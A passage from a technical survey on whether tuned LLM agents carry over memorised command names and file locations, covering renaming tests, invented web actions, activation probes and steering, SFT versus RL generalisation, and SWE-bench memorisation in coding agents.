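Comparing a tuned agent with its untuned version comes close to this. For Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld, the difference in differences is 15.8 points, which is the part of the training gain that renaming removed. But this calculation assumes that new names would lower both models' scores by the same number of points if neither had memorised anything. Suppose new names make any model fail a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise solve. An agent scoring 80 would lose 16 points and a model scoring 10 would lose two, leaving a gap of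 14 points that has nothing to do with memory. Comparing relative losses as well is safer. On ScienceWorld, the tuned agent lost 27% of its score and the untuned model lost 12%, so memory remains a good explanation there.

### Web agents that invent buttons

Invalid actions are common even without agent tuning or renaming. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites without training it further. At each step, the prompt listed every available action and included an instruction, in capital letters, not to output any other. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list.

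Most often, the model followed a plan that the site didn't support. In one episode it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Other invented elements had names such as "Explore" and "Find". These are reasonable guesses, as the drawer was in the fork task. The 32.6% covers any action that wasn't on the list, so it may also include some long element codes that the model copied wrongly.

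*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of agent failures, calls an action *hallucinated* if it conflicts with something in the agent's own context, and distinguishes three kinds of conflict. Writing `go to` when the prompt lists only `navigate to` conflicts with the instructions. Repeating a command after the environment has rejected it conflicts with the history, and clicking a search box that isn't on the page conflicts with the observation. Walking into the wrong room with a valid command is usually a mistake rather than a hallucination.

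These categories describe what an action contradicts, not where it came from, so a `go to` memorised from ALFWorld and a `go to` guessed from ordinary English belong in the same category. The benchmark's method is more useful for studying carry-over. Zhang and colleagues saved the agent's full context just before a risky decision and gave the same snapshot to different models, so the models' earlier choices couldn't affect the comparison.

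Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated on 41.6% of the snapshots and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 29.0%. The researchers selected moments where errors were likely, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. Another language model, o4-mini, did the scoring and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample. Zhang and colleagues suspect that chat training contributes to the problem by rewarding models for filling gaps with plausible content. This would be a training-related cause of invented actions, separate from memorised trajectories.

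### Predicting and correcting the errors from inside

Aghzal and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether the next action would be on the list.

The best probe reached an AUC of 0.80 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This means that it gives a random invented action a higher risk score than a random valid one 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model has already committed to the invented action before it starts writing. The probe could also be detecting something simpler, such as a page with few useful links, which makes an error likely without determining what the model will do.

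Steering gives better evidence of a cause. The researchers added a vector to the activations at layer 17, at the point where the model starts to name an element, to push them towards the "valid" side of the probe. At the best strength, this turned 85.4% of the invented actions into listed ones and 7.0% of the valid actions into invented ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and steering would have caused about half of the remaining errors. The percentages are consistent with a test on only about 41 invented actions. The listed actions that replaced invented ones exist on the page, but they may not help with the task.

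The steering depended on the layout of the prompt. When the researchers listed the available actions by number instead of in JSON, a common data format, the same vector fixed only 58.1% of the invented actions and still broke 7.0% of the valid ones. The probes also became much less accurate. They had relied partly on the original format, so a probe trained with ALFWorld's original commands might fail after the commands are renamed, even if the agent still performs well.

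Other probes seem to generalise better, though to a different kind of change. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect faulty tool calls in 18 models. Most had an AUC above 0.80, and many still scored above 0.75 on types of error missing from their training data, including invented tool names. But these probes used activations from the end of a finished call, when the faulty name was already in the text, and the researchers didn't change the prompt format. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, used a similar method to detect faulty calls with up to 86.4% accuracy.

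A model may write an invalid action even when it has the information to avoid it. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on valid plans can distinguish valid from invalid actions internally, even when their output probabilities don't reflect the difference.

### Why no small circuit turned up

Interpretability researchers have traced some simple behaviours to a *circuit*, a small set of model components that produces most of the behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues looked for one here and didn't find it.

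Researchers disturbed the model's components one at a time, adding noise to attention heads and amplifying feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) tenfold. Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these were unlike the imagined search box. For example, amplifying one layer turned a valid element name into `VA R-1000000000…`. Adjusting several components together helped only slightly. The best of more than 40 combinations fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones.

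The next test used cases where the model had invented an element whose name began with "Search" to find which part of the prompt was responsible. Garbling the action list lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, while garbling the task description left it at 0.67. So the list influenced the model even when it wrote something that wasn't on the list. It remains unclear which property of the list prompted the invention.

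The part of the prompt that mattered also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element name earlier, so it could copy the name from its history even when the list was garbled. When the researchers instead deleted the action the model had chosen and reran the step, the model invented an action in 38% of cases and otherwise picked another one from the list. The two runs soon reached different pages, so their later steps were not comparable.

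The study shows that a model without agent tuning can break an explicit rule about its action list in a third of its steps, so a high rate of invalid actions after tuning means little without a baseline. It doesn't show how a *carried-over* action arises, because the researchers did no agent tuning and the model would have learned the word "Search" from many websites. One could test for carry-over by garbling the command list for a tuned and an untuned ALFWorld agent. If only the tuned agent still wrote `go to` as its first command, the command would almost certainly come from its agent training.

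### A test protocol

The protocol below needs a tuned agent, the model it started from, and a wrapper like PIPE's.

1. Replay some known solutions through the wrapper with the new names, and check that the prompt states every name the parser requires. This rules out a broken wrapper and the hidden names that distorted the TLA+ results.

2. Run both models with the original names, on tasks that the agent didn't train on. New tasks rule out memorised solutions, though not memorised commands. Set aside any environment where either model scores close to zero, since a score with no room to fall says nothing about the cost of new names.

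3. Run both models with several sets of synonyms. The untuned model's loss is an estimate of what the new names cost without memorisation. Using several sets rules out the chance that one odd word, such as `unseal`, caused the result. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses about twenty sets of names for the four Blocksworld actions, from ordinary verbs to nonsense such as `tltezi`.

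4. Repeat the test with symbols such as `z1`. If both models cope with synonyms but fail with symbols, they probably relied on the meaning of the names rather than on having seen them in training.

5. Repeat step 3 with a lenient parser that also accepts the old names, without mentioning them in the prompt. If the tuned agent's score recovers, its plans were sound and it had failed only because it used the old names. If the score stays low, strict parsing isn't the cause.

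6. Delete the action list. An agent that does just as well without it, using the original names, can recall the commands or infer them from the rest of the prompt, though it may still use the list when there is one. With the new names and no list, every agent should fail. One that succeeds must be getting the names from somewhere else, such as a sample reply or an error message, and the other steps need repeating without that leak.

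7. Trace the first invalid action in each attempt, which rules out copies of earlier failures. Search for its wording in the training data and the current prompt, and give the untuned model the same snapshot several times. If the untuned model often writes the same thing, the action is probably a common-sense guess. Then translate the action into the new names. If `go to desk 1` works as `navigate to desk 1`, only the name was wrong. If it still fails, the agent's plan doesn't fit the environment or it has lost track of where things are.

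Researchers with enough computing time can also adapt Bisharat and colleagues' design to agents by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same trajectories with the new names. Each set of names is then familiar to one copy and new to the other. If each copy does better with the names it was trained on, the first copy's lower score with the new names can't be due only to those names being worse.

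In an invented example, renaming lowers the untuned model's score from 50 to 45 and the tuned agent's from 80 to 50. The tuned agent scores 70 with the lenient parser, so 20 of its 30 lost points are due to its use of old names. The difficulty of the new names could account for most of the other 10, since the untuned model lost a tenth of its score and a tenth of 80 is 8. The remaining 2 points could easily be noise in a test of 200 tasks.

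## Whether reinforcement learning avoids the problem

The agents that kept using old names in the renaming tests had all learned from recorded trajectories. Reinforcement fine-tuning gives a model no recorded wording to reproduce, so a model that starts out reading its command list might continue to do so. But Tajdini and colleagues' point about fixed interfaces applies here too, because remembering a command earns the same reward as looking it up. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning avoids the problem, and the experimental results conflict.

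### The original claim and the replies

The claim that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a street-navigation task, then changed one rule in the prompt for each. In the card game, the model had to combine four card values into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model used compass directions such as `north` in training, but had to use `left`, `right`, `slightly left` and `slightly right` in the test. The table shows percentage scores under the changed rules. The navigation scores are the share of correct steps.

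| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation task resembles a renaming test but is harder, because the right relative direction depends on which way the agent is facing. In the text version, the starting model already handled the new directions well. RL preserved that ability and improved it a little, while SFT on compass directions almost eliminated it. But a model that writes `north` when only `left` and `right` count will score zero even if north is the correct way to go, so the score doesn't separate navigation errors from vocabulary errors.

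Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a neat way to separate the two. They trained models on the box-pushing game Sokoban with the commands `up`, `down`, `left` and `right`, and tested them with letters, numbers or arbitrary symbols in place of the words. They also built a "fake" environment, where the prompt announced the new names but the program accepted only the old ones. A model that follows its prompt should fail there. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

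| Training | Old names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves alone | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| SFT on reasoning and moves | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

The model trained on moves alone had learned to solve the puzzles, but also to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed, which it could do without raising its training loss. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples. That definition poorly describes a model that solves 93% of its puzzles in the wrong vocabulary.

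RL did much better under new names, but it wasn't immune. Its success fell from 90% to between 55% and 76%. Its zero in the fake environment shows that it wasn't solving puzzles with the old names throughout, though it may have slipped into them now and then. Much of its advantage over the first model may also come from writing out its reasoning before each move, since SFT with reasoning did about as well on letters and numbers. When Lin and colleagues also varied the command names during training, SFT with reasoning beat RL on all three renamed versions. (They chose the checkpoint with the best average over these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat flattering.)

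Two other replies come from mathematics and bear on agents only indirectly. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 worked solutions. The model was worse at following written instructions after one pass through the data, but after eight passes it scored 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training. A comparison that stops early can therefore make SFT look worse than it is. However, more training does not reliably solve the problem. InternLM2.5-20B ended the same eight passes below its starting score, and in Gu and colleagues' eight-pass runs the gap between old and new names never closed on ScienceWorld.

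Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that RL usually gets far more data than SFT, with eight attempts at each problem instead of one correct solution. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did as well as RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, and the best mixture of data did better. However, 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so this result hardly shows that SFT can do without RL.

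The comparison closest to agents is in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another with reinforcement learning (RL) to use tools for map queries and calculations, with comparable computing budgets. Their tests include synonyms, random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`, and a familiar tool that keeps its name but whose description now forbids using it. Both agents got worse when the environment changed. The SFT agent tended to depend on memorised identifiers. The RL agent understood better what the tools meant but was poor at recognising when a task couldn't be done, which the researchers attribute to its reward.

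Reinforcement learning seems to protect a model's ability to read new names better than supervised fine-tuning on a fixed prompt. The advantage shrinks a lot when the supervised data are better, which suggests that much of it comes from the data rather than the training method.

### Prompt overfitting

Before this dispute began, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) had found that RL can leave agents dependent on the prompt layout used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, they trained small language models with RL in a text version of BabyAI and in a household game. They presented the same information in four layouts: a plain list of sections, the same sections in another order, a version with XML-like tags, and ordinary prose. Models trained on the plain list did well with it, and two of them succeeded more than 90%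 of the time in the household game. In the worst cases, switching to another layout cut success by about 30 percentage points. The researchers call this *prompt overfitting*, meaning that an agent earns significantly more reward with its training layout than with another that carries the same information.

They also compared the models' internal representations of different prompts. In the smallest model, two different situations in the same layout had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, while the same situation in two layouts had a similarity of only 0.38. Both figures were almost the same before RL training, so RL had neither created nor removed this sensitivity to layout.

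Prompt overfitting is a different failure from carry-over. Aissi and colleagues had the model score the permitted actions and choose among them, so it couldn't produce an invalid command, including one from another environment. New prompt layouts instead made it choose badly among valid commands. An RL agent can therefore depend on the form of its training prompt without producing the errors that would reveal a memorised name.

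Training on all four layouts evened out the results but lowered the best scores somewhat. Adding a training objective that pulled the representations of the same situation in different layouts closer together worked better. With this objective, the smallest model succeeded 92% of the time with a fifth layout it had never seen, compared with 77% after ordinary training on the four.

### Training in one environment and testing in five

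Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL in one environment helps or harms an agent in others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately in WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, TextCraft and SearchQA, where an agent answers questions with a search engine. Then they tested every agent in all five. Each table cell gives the 3B model's score, then the 7B model's.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
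|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 / 28.6 | 23.7 / 31.2 | 14.5 / 33.6 | 13.2 / 26.6 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
| WebShop | 87.9 / 86.5 | 25.8 / 33.3 | 18.5 / 40.8 | 23.1 / 24.1 | 70.9 / 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 23.0 / 47.1 | 41.8 / 46.1 | 22.8 / 35.3 | 12.1 / 16.8 | 65.7 / 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 / 38.3 | 22.2 / 32.2 | 73.9 / 80.9 | 11.0 / 31.5 | 63.7 / 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 21.9 / 34.3 | 23.5 / 29.6 | 24.9 / 36.1 | 91.8 / 92.0 | 64.7 / 72.9 |
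| BabyAI | 28.4 / 10.3 | 22.6 / 29.4 | 16.8 / 39.3 | 4.5 / 28.1 | 86.6 / 88.8 |

Training the 3B model in ALFWorld added 78.6 points there and 4.9 on average elsewhere. The other agents showed a similar pattern. Averaged over the five training environments, the 3B model gained 51 points in the environment it was trained in and the 7B model gained 41, while both gained a little over 3 points in held-out environments. Of the 40 held-out scores, 28 rose.

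The agents generalised very well when the interface stayed the same. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. This result is good evidence that the model learned to shop, but the hard tasks use the same commands as the easy ones, so memorised commands would have worked equally well on them.

The 7B SearchQA agent gained 18.5 points on WebShop, plausibly because of how it searches. In the transcripts Xi and colleagues print, it searches for a product's key details, while the untrained model pastes the whole instruction into the search box. Transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA was harder. They attribute this to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback, including ALFWorld's *Nothing happens*. The preprint's abstract calls transfer to unseen environments "weaker", but the conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve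 Generalization of LLM Agents?*, changes this to "unstable", which fits the table better.

A study from Meta, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), reported much less favourable results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same algorithm in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or Sokoban, and repeated every run three times. Of the 18 scores they report in environments not used in the RL run, 16 fell. For instance, RL in WebShop cut ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 10.8%.

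The starting models probably account for part of the disagreement. Llama had almost no success in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so Liu and colleagues first gave it a short round of RL in WebShop or a round of SFT on three of the environments. Some of the later losses were therefore of skills it had only just learned. The SFT round reduced losses in the three environments it covered but made them worse in Sokoban, which it left out. After RL in WebShop, Sokoban success relative to its starting value rose by 2% without the SFT round and fell by 36% with it.

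One of Liu and colleagues' results looks like carry-over. Success in ScienceWorld fell from 18.0% to 13.8% after RL in WebShop, to 13.0% after Sokoban and to 10.0% after ALFWorld, whose commands most resemble ScienceWorld's. But the differences are small, and training in ScienceWorld barely lowered success in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar text is not the main factor. They found that agents kept more of their general ability after training in environments with long observations and long plans.

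### Several environments, one after another or together

An agent that learns a second set of commands could forget the first. Xi and colleagues tested this by training the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model forgot little. For example, its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3 after it was also trained in TextCraft. The largest loss was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

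The agents usually did well in the second environment too, though not quite as well as Xi and colleagues suggest when they write that sequential training matches or exceeds training in that environment alone. All four agents that finished in WebShop scored below the agent trained only in WebShop, and all four that finished in SearchQA scored below the agent trained only in SearchQA. The agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 on BabyAI, 13 points below the agent trained only in BabyAI.

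Xi and colleagues also trained the model in all five environments, both one after another and on a random mixture. The two approaches gave similar results, judging by the charts, which show the results for the mixture as lines without exact scores. Both produced agents that did well in all five environments, which is useful if developers know where an agent will work. But because no environment was left out of training, the experiment couldn't test whether the agents read the command list or recognise each environment and recall its commands.

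The two-stage agents allow such a test, since each had three environments it had never trained in. Their results in those environments were erratic. Training in ALFWorld raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and further training in WebShop lowered it to 49.7. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues think the first order works better because it goes from an easy environment to a hard one.

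GPT-5-mini, a separate language model, sorted the agents' failed attempts into eight categories: misreading the instruction, guessing instead of using the tools, writing actions the environment can't execute, sacrificing an important constraint to a minor one, failing to check a supposed answer, losing track of earlier steps, faulty logic or arithmetic, and ending the task wrongly. Losing track of earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures on WebShop when agents had trained there and 21.9% when they had trained elsewhere. Failing to check an answer accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting.

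Most carried-over commands would count as actions the environment can't execute, but so would misspelled objects and invented buttons. Xi and colleagues also kept every environment's original names, so they couldn't count calls that used old names, as Gu and colleagues did. A few researchers have begun to vary tool names during RL, but this is a remedy and doesn't measure the problem.

### BabyAI's list of valid actions

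In the study's worst case of transfer, the 7B model's result on WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI's interface, the only one of the five that lists the valid actions at every turn. They argue that the agent comes to depend on the list, plans less, and then struggles to use valid actions in environments without one.

An agent would quite plausibly learn to use such a list, because BabyAI's list changes with every move and reading it helps. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested ALFWorld agents that had received a list of currently valid actions throughout their RL training. Such a list reveals where objects are, because it contains `take bowl 1 from cabinet 4` only if the bowl is there. The best 7B agent solved 91.8% of unseen games. It still solved 74.6% with every observation blanked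 out and only the list to read. With the observations intact but false `take` commands added to the list, it solved 83.6%, and with both changes 23.9%. The agent could evidently use either source. This makes dependence on a list possible, but it doesn't show that such dependence caused the fall on WebShop.

Xi and colleagues' results do not fit their explanation well. Training in BabyAI raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but cut its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5, while the 7B model's ALFWorld score rose slightly. Neither WebShop nor ALFWorld lists the valid actions at each turn, so if the missing list fully explained the problem, both models' scores should have fallen in both environments.

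The two-stage results fit this explanation even less well. One 7B agent was trained in BabyAI and then in ALFWorld, where it reached 92.5 without a list at each turn. It therefore no longer depended on one, yet it scored only 13.6 on WebShop. Another agent was trained in BabyAI and then in SearchQA, which has a `search` command, as WebShop does. It scored 33.7 on WebShop, above the untrained model. Perhaps BabyAI training damaged something needed for searching, and training in SearchQA restored it while training in ALFWorld did not.

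Carry-over from BabyAI is another possible explanation. BabyAI accepts the command `check available actions`, and an agent without its list of actions might well try the same command in WebShop. Counting how often it did so would easily test both explanations.

Two students at Stanford University tested the dependence explanation more directly in 2026. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of the command format. They then tested both agents with and without the list, and also in ALFWorld.

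| Agent | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.3 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Trained with the list | 32.1 | 27.3 | 1.3 |
| Trained without the list | 32.3 | 28.1 | 1.3 |

In a further test, the students added a BabyAI-style list of valid actions to every turn in ALFWorld, but both trained agents stayed at 1.3%. The students conclude that the low score comes from training in BabyAI, which specialises the model in tasks where it spots an object and goes straight to it, rather than from the interface.

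The middle column is their best evidence. If training with the list had made the agent depend on it, removing the list should have hurt that agent most. It lost 4.8 points, about as much as the agent trained without the list and less than the untrained model, which lost 8.5. But the test used only 50 tasks and a single run of each kind of training, so it could have missed a moderate dependence.

The ALFWorld column provides very little evidence. A score of 1.3% is one game out of 80, so the experiment could not have detected the kind of fall that Xi and colleagues saw in ALFWorld with the same model. The results with the added list of valid commands are slightly more informative, because an agent that can copy a valid command at every turn and still fails must have some problem besides not knowing the commands. But the problem may just be that a 3B model is bad at ALFWorld, with or without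 training.

The students' scores also differ greatly from those of Xi and colleagues, whose untrained 3B model reached 61.8 on BabyAI and 13.2 on ALFWorld. It is unclear why. Training added only 5 points on BabyAI in the students' experiment, compared with 25 in the original, and an agent that learned so little from BabyAI had less chance to come to depend on anything in it. Most importantly, the explanation was prompted by the 7B model's fall on WebShop, and the students tested neither that model nor that environment. Their work makes the explanation less likely for a lightly trained 3B agent. For the 7B agent, the objections in Xi and colleagues' own tables are stronger evidence against it.

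The students also describe an episode that looks like carry-over at first sight. An agent trained on BabyAI had to heat an apple in ALFWorld and put it in the garbage can. It went to the fridge, found no apple, and picked up a potato instead. By turn 26 it was stuck in a loop, trying to put the potato in the microwave and then writing `cool potato 1 with refrigerator 1`. ALFWorld calls this object `fridge 1`, so it returned *Nothing happens*.

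"Refrigerator" is the wrong name, but it didn't come from BabyAI, which has no refrigerators. The verb and word order are ALFWorld's. The word is ordinary English for the thing the agent had just visited, and it most likely came from the model's general knowledge of language. The students suggest that BabyAI's small vocabulary left the agent less able to name ALFWorld's objects. If so, training harmed the agent's ability to name things, but the agent did not carry over a memorised name. The potato also doesn't show that the agent learned to grab the nearest object in BabyAI, because the untrained model was just as unsuccessful in ALFWorld and may do the same. Giving the untrained model the same transcript, cut off just before the agent grabs the potato, would begin to test this.

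## Carry-over in coding assistants and robots

Coding assistants work in the same loop as agents in text games, but many of their commands are shell commands such as `cat`, which prints a file. These commands work on nearly every computer, so memorising them usually helps. Memorisation does harm when a tool, file or object is no longer where it was in training but the model acts as if it were.

### Familiar file operations and new memory tools

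In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much more readily a model uses familiar tools than new ones. A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once, so the agent needs somewhere to keep notes. It can write them to ordinary files with shell commands or use special memory tools. The researchers took six memory tools from an earlier system, AgeMem.

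They wrote pairs of calls that did the same job, one with the shell and one with a memory tool. Then they calculated how surprising each call was to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, before any further training. The surprisal of a call with tokens $y_1,\ldots,y_n$ after context $c$ is

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_j \mid c, y_{<j}),$$

which is close to zero if the model would very probably have written the call anyway. To see whether the tools' names were responsible, they split the gap between the two calls into two parts:

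$$s_{\text{mem}} - s_{\text{file}} = \left(\frac{N_{\text{mem}}}{n_{\text{mem}}} - \frac{N_{\text{file}}}{n_{\text{file}}}\right) + \left(\frac{R_{\text{mem}}}{n_{\text{mem}}} - \frac{R_{\text{file}}}{n_{\text{file}}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the total surprisal of the name's tokens, $R$ is the total for all the other tokens, and $n$ is the length of the whole call. The table shows results for four purposes, with 32 tasks each.

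| Purpose | Surprisal with shell | Extra with memory tool | Part from the name | Part from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store a note | 1.193 | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.207 |
| Retrieve it | 0.076 | 0.398 | 0.022 | 0.376 |
| Revise it | 0.252 | 0.020 | 0.038 | −0.018 |
| Remove it | 0.272 | 0.062 | 0.165 | −0.103 |

For retrieval, tokens in the memory-tool call were on average about a third less likely than tokens in the shell call. Almost none of that gap came from the name, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards the file operation itself.

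But the split depends on the call format. AgeMem has its own format, and when the researchers rewrote its calls in the model's usual one, the tool's name accounted for 0.118 of the 0.166 gap in storing. For revising and removing, the memory tools became very slightly less surprising than the shell. The name of the storing tool now had a surprisal of 6.4 per token, compared with 0.25 for `shell_command`. It stayed high, at 6.8, even when the researchers deleted the shell's documentation from the prompt.

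This doesn't have to mean that the name was unfamiliar. An agent with a shell writes `shell_command` before almost every action, so the name indicates very little about what it will do next. The name of a storing tool shows that the agent is about to save a note, which the model may not have expected at that point. With the shell, any surprise about the agent's decision comes later in the call. The split therefore can't show whether the model found the name unfamiliar or the decision unexpected.

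In a simpler test with a clearer result, the researchers renamed `shell_command` to `tool_kappa` in both the prompt and the calls. Surprisal changed by at most 0.013 for any purpose. Like the untuned models in Gu and colleagues' renaming tests, this model had little trouble using the name in its prompt.

This preference strongly affected training. Luo and colleagues trained one copy of the model with files and another with memory tools, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only success at the task. By the last quarter of training, the agent with files was saving a note, retrieving it and using it in 20.9% of episodes. The agent with memory tools tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Of those attempts, 49 failed to parse and one ran, so there was almost no successful tool use for the rewards to strengthen. The model could learn to use the tools, because with AgeMem's original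 training recipe, which rewards memory use directly, the agent completed the same sequence in 14.1% of episodes.

The researchers also trained a version that had to edit files with a tool called `apply_patch`, in the style of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. After training, 11.7% of its responses still failed to parse, compared with 0.61% over the shell agent's whole training run. Its average success rate was 48.6%, against 54.4% for the shell agent. An unfamiliar editing format evidently reduces performance, at least for a model of this size. The parsing failures count as carry-over only if the agent was writing shell-style edits instead of patches, since badly formed patches would be ordinary mistakes.

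Another result from the same study looks much more like carry-over. Luo and colleagues blocked all but one of the trained shell agent's memory files, and the agent kept trying to write to the others. In a shopping environment, where it makes six related purchases and loses its transcript after each one, its success rate fell from 97.1% to zero. A copy trained under the one-file rule learned to put all its notes in that file. The old habit did less damage in the other three environments, where the original agent still succeeded more often than the retrained copy. If the prompt announced the new rule, the agent was clearly following its training instead of its instructions. Otherwise, it could learn about the rule only from its failed writes.

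### Remembering where the bug is

Coding models also remember file locations. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the name of the software project, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed fixing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the real fix. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bugs from 12 public Python projects, OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time.

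Some reports give the answer away, so the researchers also scored the models on reports without file paths or import statements. They then repeated the test on other bugs. Averaging the scores in their charts over the ten models gives these percentages:

| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports without path hints |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63.5 | 56.8 |
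| Newer bugs in the same 12 projects | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Bugs in seven other popular projects | 50.4 | 37.4 |

Liang and colleagues attribute these results to memory of both particular bugs and the 12 projects. Memory of particular bugs is plausible because accuracy falls sharply on newer bugs in the same projects, although those bugs may also be harder to locate. The averages offer little support for memory of the projects. If the models had memorised these 12 projects unusually well, they should have located new bugs there more accurately than in other popular projects, but the scores are almost the same.

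Even in the last row, the models named the right file more than a third of the time without a hint. Much of this accuracy probably comes from useful knowledge. A programmer who knows the machine-learning library scikit-learn could also guess that a bug in its ridge classifier is somewhere under `sklearn/linear_model`.

Later work confirmed that models remember particular bugs. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes. For one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the method, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

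Detecting carry-over requires moving the file from where the model remembers it. If the file is still there, recalling its location inflates the score but isn't carry-over. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this change with a translator that works like Gu and colleagues' wrapper but renames the project's folders, files, classes and functions. Django's class `QuerySet`, for example, may become `LedgerSuite`. The researchers could also reword the bug report, reorder the code within files and rewrite the code near the bug without changing what it does. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

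| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

New names lowered scores more than any other single change. But `LedgerSuite` is also a poor name for a set of database queries, and would slow down a programmer who had never seen Django. To check whether the changes make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the changes, which they take as evidence that the tasks don't become harder. This evidence is weak, because GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its score on SWE-bench Verified, and a quarter of 19 is only about five tasks, a loss small enough for chance to hide.

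In one pair of transcripts, the agent made the same fix to a Django project with its original names and with new ones. With the original names, it searched directly in `django/db/models/` and soon found the faulty code. With the new names, it listed the folders, read tests and configuration files, and built a small example to reproduce the bug. It needed 217 actions with the new names, compared with 37 originally. Over all tasks, exploring the project accounted for more than 80% of the extra actions by GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

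The coding agent did the opposite of Agent-FLAN in ScienceWorld. It lost a useful shortcut and responded to the unfamiliar project by searching it. A harmful habit would show up as repeated attempts to open `django/db/models/` after the folder had gone. Chen and colleagues don't report such attempts separately, because they sort actions into types such as searching, reading and editing. Counting them would be easy, since their translator stores every old path. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, describes a case closer to a harmful habit, in which a model has memorised a fix but misjudges where the bug is, and so doesn't apply the fix in the right place.

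### Robots that reach for the old position

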